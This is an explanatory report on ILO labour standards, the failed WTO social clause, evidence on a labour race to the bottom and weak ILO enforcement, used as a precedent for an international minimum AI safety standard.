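# International labour standards and the failed WTO social clause as precedents for a minimum AI safety standard

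## What are labour minimums, the social clause and an AI floor?

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers jointly adopt minimum standards for work, such as a minimum working age and the right to form a union. The ILO has written these standards since 1919 but has had little power to make governments obey them.

In the 1990s the United States, some European governments and the international union movement tried to supply that power by putting labour standards into the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main trade treaties. Under their plan, a country that mistreated its workers could lose access to foreign markets. Developing countries blocked the plan, which they saw as an attempt by rich countries to keep out cheap goods, and the WTO agreements still contain no general labour rules.

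Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) have the same two parts, though the resemblance is easy to overstate. All states would impose a minimum standard on AI developers, and states that did not would face a trade penalty.

### Who votes in the ILO

The founders of the ILO had a competitive motive as well as a humane one. The preamble to its constitution describes one nation's failure to adopt humane conditions of labour as "an obstacle in the way of other nations" that want to improve their own (ILO 2015). A factory owner who shortens the working day has higher costs, and a foreign rival who does not can sell for less. If enough governments hold back or undo reforms for this reason, standards fall everywhere, which is known as a race to the bottom. In theory, a common minimum removes the competitive advantage of having the worst conditions.

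The ILO has 187 member states, according to its *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention* (2026). They meet every year at the International Labour Conference. Each sends four voting delegates: two from the government, one for the country's employers and one for its workers. The government nominates all four, but it must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations, if they exist. Delegates vote individually, so the employer and worker delegates can vote against their own government and against each other.

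A new standard needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If every member sent a full delegation, there would be 748 votes, and a standard would need 499. Governments would hold half the votes, so they could not pass a standard alone even if they all agreed. Employers would hold a quarter, which is too few to block one alone.

### Adopting a standard and ratifying it

The conference can adopt two kinds of instrument, conventions and recommendations. A convention is a treaty that any member may ratify. A recommendation is non-binding guidance that states do not ratify. According to the ILO's training centre, ITCILO, both instruments go through the same drafting and vote. Governments must also submit both to their national authorities.

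Adoption and ratification are separate steps. On 12 June 2026, for example, the conference adopted Convention No. 193, on people who find work through digital platforms such as delivery apps, but each country must still decide whether to ratify it. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) gives the vote as 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand voted against and the United Kingdom abstained. Negotiators had also planned a recommendation with more detailed advice, but ran out of time.

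Under the ILO constitution, that vote obliges every member, however it voted, to bring the new convention before the authority that can act on it, usually a parliament, within a year, or within 18 months in exceptional circumstances. The vote does not by itself oblige any government to protect delivery riders. If the authority agrees, the government registers its ratification and must then put the convention into effect, once it is in force, and report on it every year. If the authority refuses, the government only has to report to the ILO occasionally on its law and practice and on what prevents it from ratifying. Convention No. 193 takes effect 12 months after two members have registered ratifications, according to the news agency UNB, and only for states that have ratified it.

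So a big majority at the conference is a poor guide to how many countries will take on an obligation. Lim's *The Social Clause* reports that at the end of 1996, 140 countries had ratified the ILO's 1930 convention against forced labour, but only 50 had ratified its 1973 convention on the minimum age for work.

The constitution also says that a convention never displaces a law or agreement that treats workers better, so every convention sets a minimum that countries are free to exceed. Another clause requires the conference to consider countries where "the imperfect development of industrial organization" makes conditions different, and to suggest modifications for them. The worry that a single standard might fit rich countries better than poor ones therefore dates from the start of the system.

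### The core labour standards

Most ILO conventions deal with particular trades or technical matters. A handful have a higher standing, and these are the core labour standards, the ones that campaigners wanted to enforce through trade:

- freedom of association and the right to bargain collectively (Conventions 87 and 98);
- the ban on forced labour (Conventions 29 and 105);
- the ban on child labour (Convention 138, and from 1999 Convention 182 on its worst forms);
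- the ban on discrimination at work, including unequal pay for men and women (Conventions 100 and 111).

In 2022 the ILO added a safe and healthy working environment to its list of fundamental rights. This addition played no part in the 1990s proposals for a WTO social clause.

The core standards do not cover wages. Lim, who argues for enforcing the standards through trade, stresses this because opponents often said the aim was a world minimum wage. A country can respect every standard and still have very cheap labour, though the two sides never agreed on whether labour would stay as cheap once workers could form unions.

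The core standards also cover states that have not ratified the conventions behind them. The ILO's 1998 Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work commits every member to respect these rights because it is a member. The Declaration is soft law, a formal commitment without the force of a treaty. Politakis, the legal adviser at the ILO's secretariat, expects critics to keep raising this point even after the 2022 addition.

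### The WTO and its power to punish

The WTO succeeded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty, in 1995. Its 166 members account for 98% of world trade, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *World Trade Organization* (2026). The WTO administers trade agreements, hosts negotiations on new ones and runs a procedure for settling disputes. Its members are governments and customs territories, so unions and employers have no vote.

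WTO members promise one another not to discriminate. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, a country that charges a 10% tariff on shirts from one member must charge the same on shirts from all the others. Under the national treatment rule, once a foreign shirt has cleared customs, the government must treat it no worse than a shirt made at home. Exceptions include free trade agreements and special terms for developing countries. But a tariff aimed only at shirts from a country that jails union organisers would, on its face, break the most-favoured-nation rule. Anyone who wanted such a tariff needed either a new treaty provision or a good argument that an existing exception covered it.

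New provisions are very hard to get through the WTO because it works by consensus, so any member can block a decision by objecting. In March 2026 members tried to extend a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions that they had renewed periodically since 1998, but Brazil and Turkey blocked the deal. Three months later the United States voted against Convention No. 193 at the ILO, and the convention passed anyway. New standards are fairly easy to get through the ILO, but they have been harder to enforce than WTO rules.

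A government that thinks another has broken a WTO agreement must first ask for talks. If the talks have not settled the dispute after 60 days, it can ask for a panel, usually of three people, to hear the case. If the panel finds a breach and the losing government does not correct it within a reasonable time, the winner may ask permission to retaliate, typically by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The WTO grants permission unless every member, including the winner, agrees to refuse it, which reverses its usual consensus rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade Organization (WTO)* calls such decisions "virtually automatic". The old GATT had no such rule, so a government could block the case against itself.

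Appeals from panels used to go to a standing Appellate Body, but the United States, under successive presidents, refused to agree to new appointments, and in 2019 the body had too few members left to function. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports how long the refusal has lasted. A government that loses before a panel can now stall the case by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members, unless both sides have joined the substitute arrangement that Canada, China, the European Union and some others use. At the height of the labour campaign, before any of this had happened, campaigners saw a new court whose rulings came with a penalty.

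### The social clause

The ILO had labour standards but no penalty for breaking them. *Trade Policy and Labour Standards* (Howse, 2005) describes the ILO's usual tools as investigation, public reporting and technical assistance. The WTO had a penalty that governments take seriously but no labour standards, so bringing the standards into the WTO looked like the obvious solution.

The repair was called a social clause, a provision that makes trade benefits depend on respect for labour standards. It is one kind of linkage, which means any arrangement that ties market access to a non-trade standard, such as one on labour or the environment.

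American law already contained something close to a social clause, and Lim describes how it was applied in Honduras. In August 1995 managers at a garment factory in one of the country's free trade zones took aside 25 workers, most of them leaders of a new union, and locked the other 500 or so in the factory. That night security guards attacked the workers with clubs and tear gas, and fired shots. The United States could withdraw the low tariffs Honduras had under the Generalised System of Preferences, a programme for developing countries that carries conditions on workers' rights. At the end of the year the two governments signed an agreement on measures to bring the zones into line with those conditions.

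In that case one large importer was rule-maker, judge and enforcer. Under the WTO clause that Lim and others wanted, member states would instead have had to agree on sanctions jointly, and would probably have used them only after negotiation had failed.

Many developing countries were not persuaded. According to the WTO's guide to the dispute, they saw the campaign as a bid by industrial nations to undermine the advantage of lower-wage trading partners, and as little more than "a smokescreen for protectionism". Disguised protectionism means shielding domestic producers from foreign competition under cover of another aim. The charge is hard to prove or refute, because a tariff on Honduran shirts protects American shirt makers equally well whether the government imposes it to help them or out of real concern for Honduran seamstresses.

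### An AI floor

An AI floor is an agreed international minimum of safety rules that every participating state must impose on AI developers. Suppose, for example, that thirty states agree on a rule for frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. Before releasing such a model, a company must test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, and must give the results to a national regulator. Each state writes the rule into its own law and may require more. To help enforce the rule, the thirty states might also refuse to let companies from states without it sell AI services to their citizens. This would be conditional market access, and under some proposals an international body would certify which states qualify.

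Convention No. 193 is not an AI floor in this sense, although the ILO describes it in similar language. The ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* says that the convention establishes "a floor of protections" and applies to automated systems that monitor or evaluate workers, including those that may use AI. It is meant to protect workers, such as a courier whose account is cut off by an algorithm, and does not address whether the underlying model is safe to release.

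Labour standards and AI safety are alike in that competition discourages both. A government that makes its developers spend months on testing may fear that developers elsewhere will skip the tests and sell first, much as a factory owner who shortens the working day fears his rival. They differ in who gets hurt. When a state lets employers lock workers in a factory, most of the victims are its own people, and it can tell foreign critics that the matter is domestic. A dangerous model released in one country can do damage in all the others, so foreigners have their own grounds to object. This gives an AI floor a justification that the social clause mostly lacked, but it does not show that excluded states would accept the terms.

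The labour history therefore raises the questions of whether the states shut out by an AI floor would call it disguised protectionism, and whether the floor would go unenforced. Solving one problem may worsen the other, because the most obvious way to enforce a standard is a trade penalty, and the threat of trade penalties led developing countries to call the social clause protectionist.

### Turning points

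- **1919:** The peace settlement after the First World War creates the ILO.
- **1948:** The Havana Charter for a world trade body includes a clause on fair labour standards, but never takes effect.
- **1994:** Governments sign the agreement that creates the WTO, and debate whether to add a social clause.
- **1996:** WTO ministers in Singapore leave labour standards to the ILO.
- **1998:** The ILO adopts its Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work.
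- **1999:** WTO ministers in Seattle take up labour standards again and reach no agreement.
- **2001:** WTO ministers in Doha reaffirm the Singapore position.
- **2026:** The United States ties tariffs to forced labour.

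## Do countries lower labour standards to win trade and investment?

The main economic argument for an international minimum is that countries would otherwise undercut one another. Heintz (2019) describes this race to the bottom as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose two countries, A and B, compete for the same garment factories. Each can keep its labour standards high or let them slip. The numbers below are invented scores for how well each country does, with A's score first.

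| | B stays high | B goes low |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays high** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes low** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its standards high, A scores 4 by lowering its own and 3 by keeping them high. If B lowers its standards, A scores 2 by lowering its own and 1 by keeping them high. So A does better by lowering its standards whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both lower their standards and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had kept them high. Lim, drawing on the legal scholar Brian Langille, stresses that this can happen even to countries that start with identical standards.

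Now suppose a trade organisation imposes a penalty of 1.5 on any country that goes low. A country that goes low alone gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by staying high. If its rival has gone low, it gets 0.5 by following and 1 by staying high. Without the penalty, going low would gain it 1 in either case, so any penalty above 1 makes high standards the better choice whatever the other country does. Both countries then stay high, and neither is penalised. But if the organisation catches only one offender in four, the penalty must be above 4 to have the same effect.

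The table also fits two states deciding whether to make AI developers test their models before release, as long as a state gains by not requiring tests while the other does. One difference is that the payoff of 1 could be far lower for AI, because a rival's untested model can do damage across borders. That damage would not make a state less tempted to forgo testing rules, because it would come whatever rules the state set for its own developers. The temptation would weaken only if the state feared its own developers' models.

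### Are the scores realistic?

The result depends heavily on two of the scores. The 4 is based on the assumption that a country gains by lowering its standards alone. If it scored only 2.5, perhaps because badly treated workers produce less, it would prefer to keep its standards high as long as its rival did, and the two countries would need reassurance more than penalties. The 1 is based on the assumption that undercutting hurts the country that keeps its standards high. If that country still scored 3, it would have no reason to lower its standards in response.

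Economists have doubted both numbers. Brown (2000), in *International Trade and Core Labour Standards*, reviewed their arguments. One is that competition between employers protects workers even without a law, because a firm that cuts benefits without raising pay will lose its workers to other firms. This argument is weaker where workers can't easily move or find out what other firms pay. Another is that most countries are too small to affect world prices, so one country's standards make no difference to the rest. Lim replies that a country can lose its share of trade to a rival even if world prices stay the same. The small-country argument has little force in frontier AI, because a handful of countries host the leading developers.

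There is also an argument for a common minimum even if no country is lowering its standards to compete. In a closed economy, a firm can pass some of the cost of better conditions on to its customers. Once the economy opens to trade, world markets set the price, so the firm or its workers must bear the whole cost. If every exporting country adopts the standard together, the world price rises and customers again pay part of the cost. Joint action could therefore make a good standard easier to enact.

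The main rival explanation for low standards is poverty. Krueger (1996), in *Observations on International Labor Standards and Trade*, found that child labour declines sharply as national income rises. Panagariya, in *Trade-Labour Link*, argues that countries rarely set labour standards to influence trade. He points out that India had child labour long before trade mattered much to its economy. Some of its other labour laws were so strict that many firms could survive only behind high tariffs. A government trying to increase exports would avoid such laws.

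Both explanations could be right. In *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, Im and McLaren built a model in which opening to trade makes countries richer, and richer countries choose stricter standards. But new competitors in the model can also push standards down at the margin. In related work, Im and McLaren (2021) concluded that theory gives no reason to expect a race to the bottom rather than a race to the top, so the question has to be answered with data.

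### Do low standards win exports or investment?

In 1996 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, published an influential study of this question, *Trade, Employment and Labour Standards*. The study used freedom of association to represent the core labour standards as a whole. According to Lim, it found that differences in union rights had no detectable effect on countries' trade performance. American importers, for example, paid similar prices for textiles from developing countries with very different union rights. The study also found that after 17 economies improved freedom of association, economic growth rose significantly in six, fell significantly in eight and did not change in three.

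This is weak evidence that standards have no effect. As Lim notes, the researchers measured only one right, used economy-wide figures and did not separate the effect of union rights from those of technology, oil prices or economic policy. They could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The economist Dani Rodrik controlled for more of these factors in regressions published in 1996, which Brown describes in detail. He used several measures of labour standards, including ratified ILO conventions, legal working hours and an index of how poorly countries restricted child labour. His data came from the 1980s and covered every country that reported the necessary figures.

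Rodrik first found that lower labour standards seemed to go with lower labour costs. Among countries at a given income level, tightening child labour law or its enforcement by one step was associated with labour costs $4,849 to $8,710 higher per worker. He did not believe that child labour law alone could have such a large effect, and treated the child labour index as a proxy for labour standards in general.

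The cheaper labour seems to have done little to increase trade or investment. Rodrik tested whether labour standards were related to the share of textiles and clothing in each country's non-fuel exports, after controlling for population density and schooling. Most of the standards made no significant difference. Longer legal working hours did go with a higher share, and so did child labour in some of the regressions for poorer countries. American companies invested less in countries with more child labour and weaker democracy, the opposite of what a race to the bottom would predict. Investors may avoid countries with child labour, but Brown adds that the causation could run the other way, because countries that fail to attract investors may stay poor and depend on child labour.

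The OECD's *International Trade and Core Labour Standards* (2000), for which Brown wrote her review, found no robust evidence that countries with low standards were havens for foreign firms. Countries that did not respect the core standards received a very small share of the world's foreign investment. China was a "notable exception", and an important one for governments deciding whether low standards would benefit their economies.

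William Olney reached a different answer in *A Race to the Bottom?* (2013). He found that countries that loosened employment protection (the rules on hiring and firing) attracted more foreign investment, and that countries undercut one another's rules. But employment protection is not a core labour standard. A government could make it easy to dismiss workers and still let them form unions. The OECD had already warned that core standards and other labour rules may have opposite economic effects, so Olney's result may not apply to the standards in the social clause.

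Any gain from low standards may be small. ILO studies in India, which Lim cites, estimated that child labour saved less than 5% of the final price of glass bangles and 5–10% of the price of carpets. Many loom owners were poor contractors with such thin margins that even this saving gave them a reason to use child labour. If gains are typically this small, a small penalty would cancel them, provided offenders expected to pay it.

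### Do countries follow one another down?

Countries can race to lower labour standards if their governments believe that low standards attract investment, even if they don't. The more direct test for such a race is therefore whether one country's standards fall when other countries' standards fall.

Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, ran this test on 135 countries over 17 years and found that standards did move together. Their earlier working paper, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (2011), gives detailed results for 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002. They used an index of 37 kinds of union rights violations, on which a higher score means better protection. For each country, they averaged the scores of all the others, giving more weight to larger economies on the theory that governments watch these more closely.

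If all other countries' scores fell by one point, a country's own score fell by 0.41 points. A fall of one standard deviation (2.4 points) elsewhere went with a fall of about one point at home, or 3.8% of the average score. The relationship was strongest among countries whose standards were already low. In that half of the sample, a fall of one standard deviation elsewhere went with a 4.3% fall in how well countries respected union rights in practice, compared with 0.8% in the other half.

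These results also suggest that poverty does not fully explain weak labour standards. Income and union rights were almost uncorrelated in the sample, and signs of competition were, if anything, clearer among the richer developing countries. Poverty seems to explain child labour better than it explains the suppression of unions, since a government needs no money to let workers organise and may refuse for political reasons.

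A serious weakness of the study is that a world recession could push standards down in many countries at once without any of them competing. Researchers usually guard against this by letting the regression adjust for each year separately, but when Davies and Vadlamannati did so, the relationship went from positive to strongly negative. They argue that the adjustment itself causes this, because a country with high standards is left out of its own comparison average, which is therefore automatically lower than the average for a country with low standards. Their argument is reasonable, but the steady downward trend they allowed for instead can't capture a sudden shock in a particular year, so some of the apparent copying may be countries reacting to the same shock.

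Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, designed a stricter test for exports. They reasoned that Cambodia should be influenced much more by a country that sells similar goods in large quantities than by a big economy that sells something else. They also looked only at cases where competitors' treatment of unions had worsened, because a race to the bottom should show up there. They used two sets of countries, 137 from 1985 to 2002 and 144 from 1994 to 2010.

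They found no race in either set. The estimated effect of competitors' practices was 0.004 (standard error 0.025) in the first set and −0.025 (standard error 0.060) in the second, neither meaningfully different from zero. They also found no sign of regulatory chill, in which governments keep their standards but don't raise them for fear of losing business. Nearly all of their alternative tests gave similar results, except one that used very broad product categories and gave a weak positive result.

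Davies and Vadlamannati studied competition for investment, while Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi tested competition for exports, so their findings don't directly contradict each other. A factory owner choosing between countries can bargain with each government first, but an exporter's customers may never deal with a government. Still, the evidence for a race over investment comes from the less demanding test. Both studies measure union rights, and Janz and Messerschmidt point out that researchers lack comparable data on a wider range of labour rights. Both studies could therefore have missed a race in safety or working hours.

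### Weak laws, weak enforcement and export zones

The evidence best supports a fairly narrow race to the bottom, in which some governments, mostly in countries where standards are already low, compete for investment by failing to enforce their labour laws. There is weaker evidence that governments compete by weakening the laws themselves, and almost none that exports drive a general race.

In Davies and Vadlamannati's working paper, the link between countries' labour standards was clear for practices, meaning recorded violations of union rights. For laws, the link was not significant when larger economies were given more weight, although it appeared under two other weightings. Keeping a union law but ignoring complaints is much less conspicuous than repealing it, which can draw criticism from abroad.

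Governments can also confine low standards to export processing zones, areas where firms import materials duty-free and export the finished goods. Lim gives examples from the 1980s and 1990s. Bangladesh barred workers in its zones from forming unions, and Pakistan exempted its zones from the law that gave other workers this right. The Dominican Republic's 1992 labour code protected unions in its zones, but employers ignored it, and by early 1996 only eight of the 114 registered unions there could function. In El Salvador the authorities did little about employers who dismissed union members, partly for fear of losing investors.

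Such zones may not show up in national figures, since most of a country's workers are outside them. Research that Brown reviewed found that wages in the zones were generally higher than in the surrounding economy, though unions were rare. Singapore shows how far pay and union rights can diverge. To attract foreign investors after 1965, its government restricted collective bargaining and did not allow strikes as a way of settling disputes. Yet from 1979 to 1981 its national wage council set out to raise wages by 12% a year.

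An international minimum that covered only national laws would miss many cases where countries weaken labour standards in practice but not in law. Davies and Vadlamannati found that countries that had ratified the two ILO conventions on union rights had better laws but worse practices. The OECD examined 69 countries that had ratified both conventions and found no sign of substantial overall progress in reducing violations.

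## Why are ILO standards weakly enforced?

The ILO can require a government to report on how it treats workers and can criticise it publicly, but it cannot fine the government, block its exports or expel it. A government willing to tolerate the criticism has little else to fear unless other governments act. Myanmar is the fullest recent example, because its case went through nearly every stage of the ILO's procedures between 2021 and 2025.

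### From ratification to a commission of inquiry

In February 2021 Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government. Within weeks it outlawed 16 labour organisations, and it later jailed trade unionists and forced civilians to work for its troops. These acts violated the ILO's conventions on forced labour (No. 29) and freedom of association (No. 87), which Myanmar had ratified in 1955.

States ratify ILO conventions voluntarily, but withdrawing is harder. The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919) requires a state to give two years' notice before leaving the ILO, and the conventions it has ratified still bind it afterwards for the period each one specifies.

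A government writes its own reports on how it applies a convention, so it can easily leave out the worst problems. As a check, it must send copies to the country's main unions and employers' organisations, which can send the ILO their own comments.

A Committee of Experts reads governments' reports. Its 20 members serve as individuals and are appointed by the Governing Body, an executive of 28 government, 14 employer and 14 worker members. The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) describes two kinds of comment the experts can make. A "direct request" asks for technical details or more information, and an "observation" identifies a serious problem. The experts can't inspect a workplace on their own authority. If a government sends no report, they can only ask again and state publicly that the report is missing.

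Each June a committee of the International Labour Conference, with government, employer and worker members, takes up about two dozen of the experts' observations. It calls on the governments concerned to explain themselves and adopts conclusions on what they should change. A government can stay away, or attend and change nothing. The committee examined Myanmar in 2022, according to *Why democracy in Myanmar demands an Article 33 resolution not technical cooperation*, a paper by ITUC-Asia Pacific, the regional arm of the main international union federation.

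Without waiting for this cycle, any union or employers' organisation can make a "representation" that a government is not observing a convention it has ratified. The Governing Body may then invite the government to reply. If the reply is late or unsatisfactory, the only penalty the Governing Body can impose is to publish the exchange.

The Committee on Freedom of Association, which the Governing Body set up in 1951, examines complaints about union rights. It can examine any member, including one that never ratified Convention 87, on the ground that every state accepts the principle of freedom of association when it joins the ILO. It considered Myanmar three times between 2021 and 2024. It has also criticised the United States, which has not ratified the convention. In 2007 it asked the US government to work for the repeal of a North Carolina law that bars public bodies from signing collective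 agreements with unions, but the state kept the law.

The most serious procedure is a complaint under Article 26 of the constitution. A state can file one against another state if both have ratified the relevant convention, and a conference delegate can also file one. The Governing Body may appoint a commission of inquiry, with or without a complaint, to investigate and recommend remedies.

States hardly ever complain about one another, perhaps because they would invite complaints in return, so most complaints come from worker delegates. The threat of a commission of inquiry can be enough to bring about reform. In 2014 worker delegates complained about Qatar's treatment of migrant workers. The Governing Body put off appointing a commission while Qatar negotiated, and closed the case in 2017 after Qatar agreed to a programme of reforms. Qatar later scrapped the rule that migrants needed their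 employer's permission to change jobs. But Qatar was due to host the 2022 football World Cup, so it had more reason than most states to worry about bad publicity.

Myanmar's generals had less to lose. The Governing Body appointed a commission in 2022, and in August 2023 it found serious breaches of both conventions. Every ILO member must give such a commission the information it holds, but the commission cannot enter a country without the government's permission. Once the commission has reported, the government has three months to accept the recommendations or take the case to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations. The court's ruling would be final, but if the government ignored it, the ILO's only remedy would be Article 33, the same as if the government had ignored the commission.

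### What happened when the ILO used Article 33?

Article 33 lets the Governing Body propose to the conference any step it considers "wise and expedient" to make a government comply. The article lists no penalties. The conference can cut back the ILO's own dealings with the country, but it has to ask other states to take any measure that would hurt the country's economy. The conference has used Article 33 three times.

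The first was against an earlier military government in Myanmar. A commission reported in 1998 that the army was forcing civilians to carry its supplies and build its roads and camps. The government had refused to let the commission in, so the commission took evidence in neighbouring countries. According to a record at Burma Library, the conference in 2000 asked governments, employers and unions to review their relations with Myanmar and make sure these did not help forced labour continue.

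The response was patchy. The European Union had already withdrawn Myanmar's tariff preferences over forced labour in 1997. The United States banned imports from Myanmar in 2003. Congress cited the ILO resolution among its reasons, but the ban came just weeks after a mob attacked the convoy of the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi. Myanmar's neighbours kept trading with it.

Even so, the government made concessions. It issued an order against forced labour in 2000 and accepted an ILO liaison officer in 2002. In 2007, a few months after the Governing Body had discussed taking the matter to the ICJ, the government agreed that victims could complain through the ILO without reprisal. Forced labour continued, but the ILO could now receive complaints from inside the country. The larger improvements followed the political opening of 2011. The conference lifted most of its measures in 2012 and the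 rest in 2013, when the European Union also restored the trade preferences. Article 33 probably helped to win the liaison officer and the complaints procedure, but it is much harder to credit it with the end of military rule.

Belarus faced a trade penalty long before the ILO invoked Article 33. A commission reported in 2004 that the government was interfering with independent unions, and the European Union withdrew the country's tariff preferences in 2007, but Belarus still did not comply. In 2022 its courts dissolved the independent unions and its police jailed their leaders, including Aliaksandr Yarashuk, a member of the ILO's Governing Body. The ILO's conference invoked Article 33 in June 2023. By then Western governments had imposed heavy sanctions over the repression of protests and the invasion of Ukraine, so the resolution could add little pressure. Russia, the country's main trading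 partner, had no interest in imposing penalties of its own, and the government did not restore the unions.

The conference addressed Myanmar again on 5 June 2025. It asked states, companies and unions to ensure they were not helping the military government, and to review investments, supply chains and the flow of weapons, jet fuel and money, according to the human rights group Fortify Rights (2025). ITUC-Asia Pacific's *ILO invokes Article 33 on Myanmar* (2025) reports that the conference adopted the resolution by consensus. Russia, Belarus, Laos and China opposed it, according to *ILO Takes Bold Action Against Myanmar Junta's Labour and Human Rights Abuses* by APHEDA, an Australian union aid agency, but they evidently did not force a vote.

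The military government called the decision "politically motivated" and said it would have no effect on business in Myanmar, according to Media Selangor's *Myanmar junta rejects UN labour resolution as politically driven* (2025). So far, its prediction about business has been mostly right. In July 2025 the United States lifted its sanctions on several companies and individuals linked to the military. A year after the resolution, the union federation IndustriALL was still asking governments for more sanctions and an end to trade preferences, according to Singsit's *IndustriALL demands ILO cut funding to Myanmar junta over labour abuse* (2026).

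Abuses have also continued. *Myanmar labour union files ILO complaint over junta's tax and remittance demands* (Aung Naing, 2026) reports a new complaint about a rule that Myanmar's workers abroad must send home 25% of their wages. The ILO plans to discuss the complaint in February 2027. But the authorities do seem to want their place in the organisation back. In September 2026 they were asking other South-East Asian states to support their return to ILO meetings, according to Radio Free Asia's Burmese service (2026). Exclusion evidently matters to them, but not enough to make them let unions operate.

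### Does Convention 87 protect the right to strike?

All of these procedures depend on someone having the authority to decide what a convention requires. Since 1989, employers have disputed who has that authority, and in 2012 the dispute halted part of the supervisory system for a year.

Convention 87 gives workers' organisations the right to organise their "activities" and formulate their "programmes", but it does not mention strikes. In 1959 the Committee of Experts thought that a ban on strikes might conflict with the convention, and by 1992 it had concluded that the right to organise activities included the right to strike. Five commissions of inquiry took the same view, beginning with one on Greece in 1971 and including one in 1984 on Poland, whose communist government had suppressed the Solidarity union.

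Employers' representatives began to object to the experts' reading in 1989, as the Cold War was ending. A common explanation is that they had tolerated it while it embarrassed communist governments. Their practical reason to object also grew as courts and trade negotiators began to use the experts' comments, even though these are not binding. In 2008, for example, the European Court of Human Rights took account of the ILO's readings of Convention 87 in a case on Turkish public employees.

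At the 2012 conference the employers refused to discuss any case that involved Convention 87 or the right to strike. They argued that the experts had invented a rule that governments, employers and workers had never agreed to. The unions would not accept a list that left those cases out, so the conference committee examined no breaches of any convention that year, including those on forced and child labour. The committee resumed its work in 2013, but its conclusions have excluded the right to strike ever since.

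In 2013 the employers also argued that the experts had no authority to settle disputes about the meaning of a convention, because the ILO's constitution sends those disputes to the ICJ. Yet when the unions asked the Governing Body ten years later to refer their dispute to the ICJ, the employers objected that negotiation was the right method, as the International Organisation of Employers explains in *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue*. The Governing Body referred the question anyway in November 2023.

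On 21 May 2026 the court held by ten votes to four that Convention 87 protects the right to strike. It first reasoned that strikes are one of the main ways unions defend their members, so they fall within the ordinary meaning of union "activities" in the treaty, and that nothing in the text excludes them.

The court then asked whether the states that had ratified the convention agreed on this. A large majority did, but some had openly disagreed, so the states' conduct alone did not establish agreement. The court instead found a common understanding in two UN human rights treaties of 1966, one of which expressly protects the right to strike. All but eight parties to Convention 87 have joined that treaty, and all but four have joined at least one of the two. The employers relied on the drafting records, but these did not help either side, because governments in 1947 and 1948 had mostly discussed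 strikes by public officials.

The Court's reasoning is weakest where it relies on the 1966 treaties. A state could accept a right to strike in one treaty without agreeing that an older treaty, supervised by different bodies, already contained it. UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* reports that Judge Peter Tomka, who dissented, thought the majority had stretched the convention beyond what states had accepted. *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning* (Pradhan, 2026) agrees with the majority's conclusion but questions its treatment of state consent.

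The opinion is advisory, so it does not bind states, though it would bind any tribunal the ILO created to interpret conventions. The employers would also find it awkward to reject, since they had insisted that only this court could decide. The basic question of whether the convention contains the right at all is therefore probably settled.

The court declined to say what the right to strike covers or what conditions a government may attach to it, so a government can accept the opinion and still argue that it may, for example, ban strikes by nurses or require two weeks' notice. The unions originally wanted to ask the court whether the experts could set such limits, but the Governing Body dropped that question before voting. The court said that it may give "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies, which helps the experts, but that it is not obliged to follow them. The ILO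 expected its Governing Body to discuss the next steps in November 2026.

### Did the 1998 Declaration weaken the system?

A ruling on Convention 87 has little effect on states that never ratified it. In 1998, two years after WTO ministers left labour standards to the ILO, the organization tried to reach those states with its Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work. Its conference adopted the Declaration by 273 votes to none, with 43 abstentions.

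The Declaration applies to every ILO member. A state that has not ratified one of the fundamental conventions reports each year on what it is doing about the principle that convention covers, and the ILO offers help. The Declaration created no new complaints procedure. Many developing countries had insisted on this because they feared that findings against them would become grounds for trade sanctions. They also secured a statement that labour standards should not be used for protectionist purposes.

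So the Declaration commits the United States to freedom of association, but not to the detailed rules that the experts have drawn from Convention 87. In *'Core Labour Standards' and the Transformation of the International Labour Rights Regime* (2004), the human rights lawyer Philip Alston argued that this distinction was dangerous because broad principles would push aside precise legal rights. A government or company could then announce its support for core labour standards and decide for itself what they required. He also objected that the Declaration's choice of rights seemed to demote standards on wages, hours and safety, which affect workers every day.

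Brian Langille replied in *Core Labour Rights – The True Story* (2005) that Alston was defending a system that had not worked well, since many states had ratified conventions and then ignored them. Langille also denied that the selection of core rights was arbitrary. He argued that workers who are free to organise, and who cannot be enslaved or excluded, can press for better wages and hours themselves, at a level their economy can support. Francis Maupain, a former legal adviser to the ILO, added in *Revitalization Not Retreat* (2005) that the Declaration left states bound by the conventions they had ratified and placed at least some obligations on states that had not ratified them.

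Later events support Maupain on the narrow question of ratification. Fifty countries had ratified the minimum age convention by the end of 1996, and more than 170 have now. In 2020 the convention on the worst forms of child labour became the first ILO convention ratified by every member. The ILO had begun a ratification campaign before the Declaration, so the Declaration can't explain all of the increase, but it plainly did not make states lose interest in conventions.

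Alston's worry about the detailed rules has held up better. Employers attacked those rules in 2012, although they relied on the text of Convention 87, not the Declaration. His complaint about the choice of rights lost some force in 2022, when the ILO added safety to the list, though the list still excludes wages and hours.

### Does ratification change how states behave?

According to Novitz and Hendy's *'Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards'* (2026), 158 countries have ratified Convention 87. That is 84% of the ILO's members, but China, India, the United States and Brazil, which together have about two-fifths of the world's people, have not ratified it.

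The United States has ratified 14 ILO conventions, but only two of the ten that the ILO now classes as fundamental: the 1957 convention on forced labour and the convention on the worst forms of child labour. American policy has been to ratify a convention only if the country's law already complies with it, so ratification commits the government to keep its existing standards but does not raise them.

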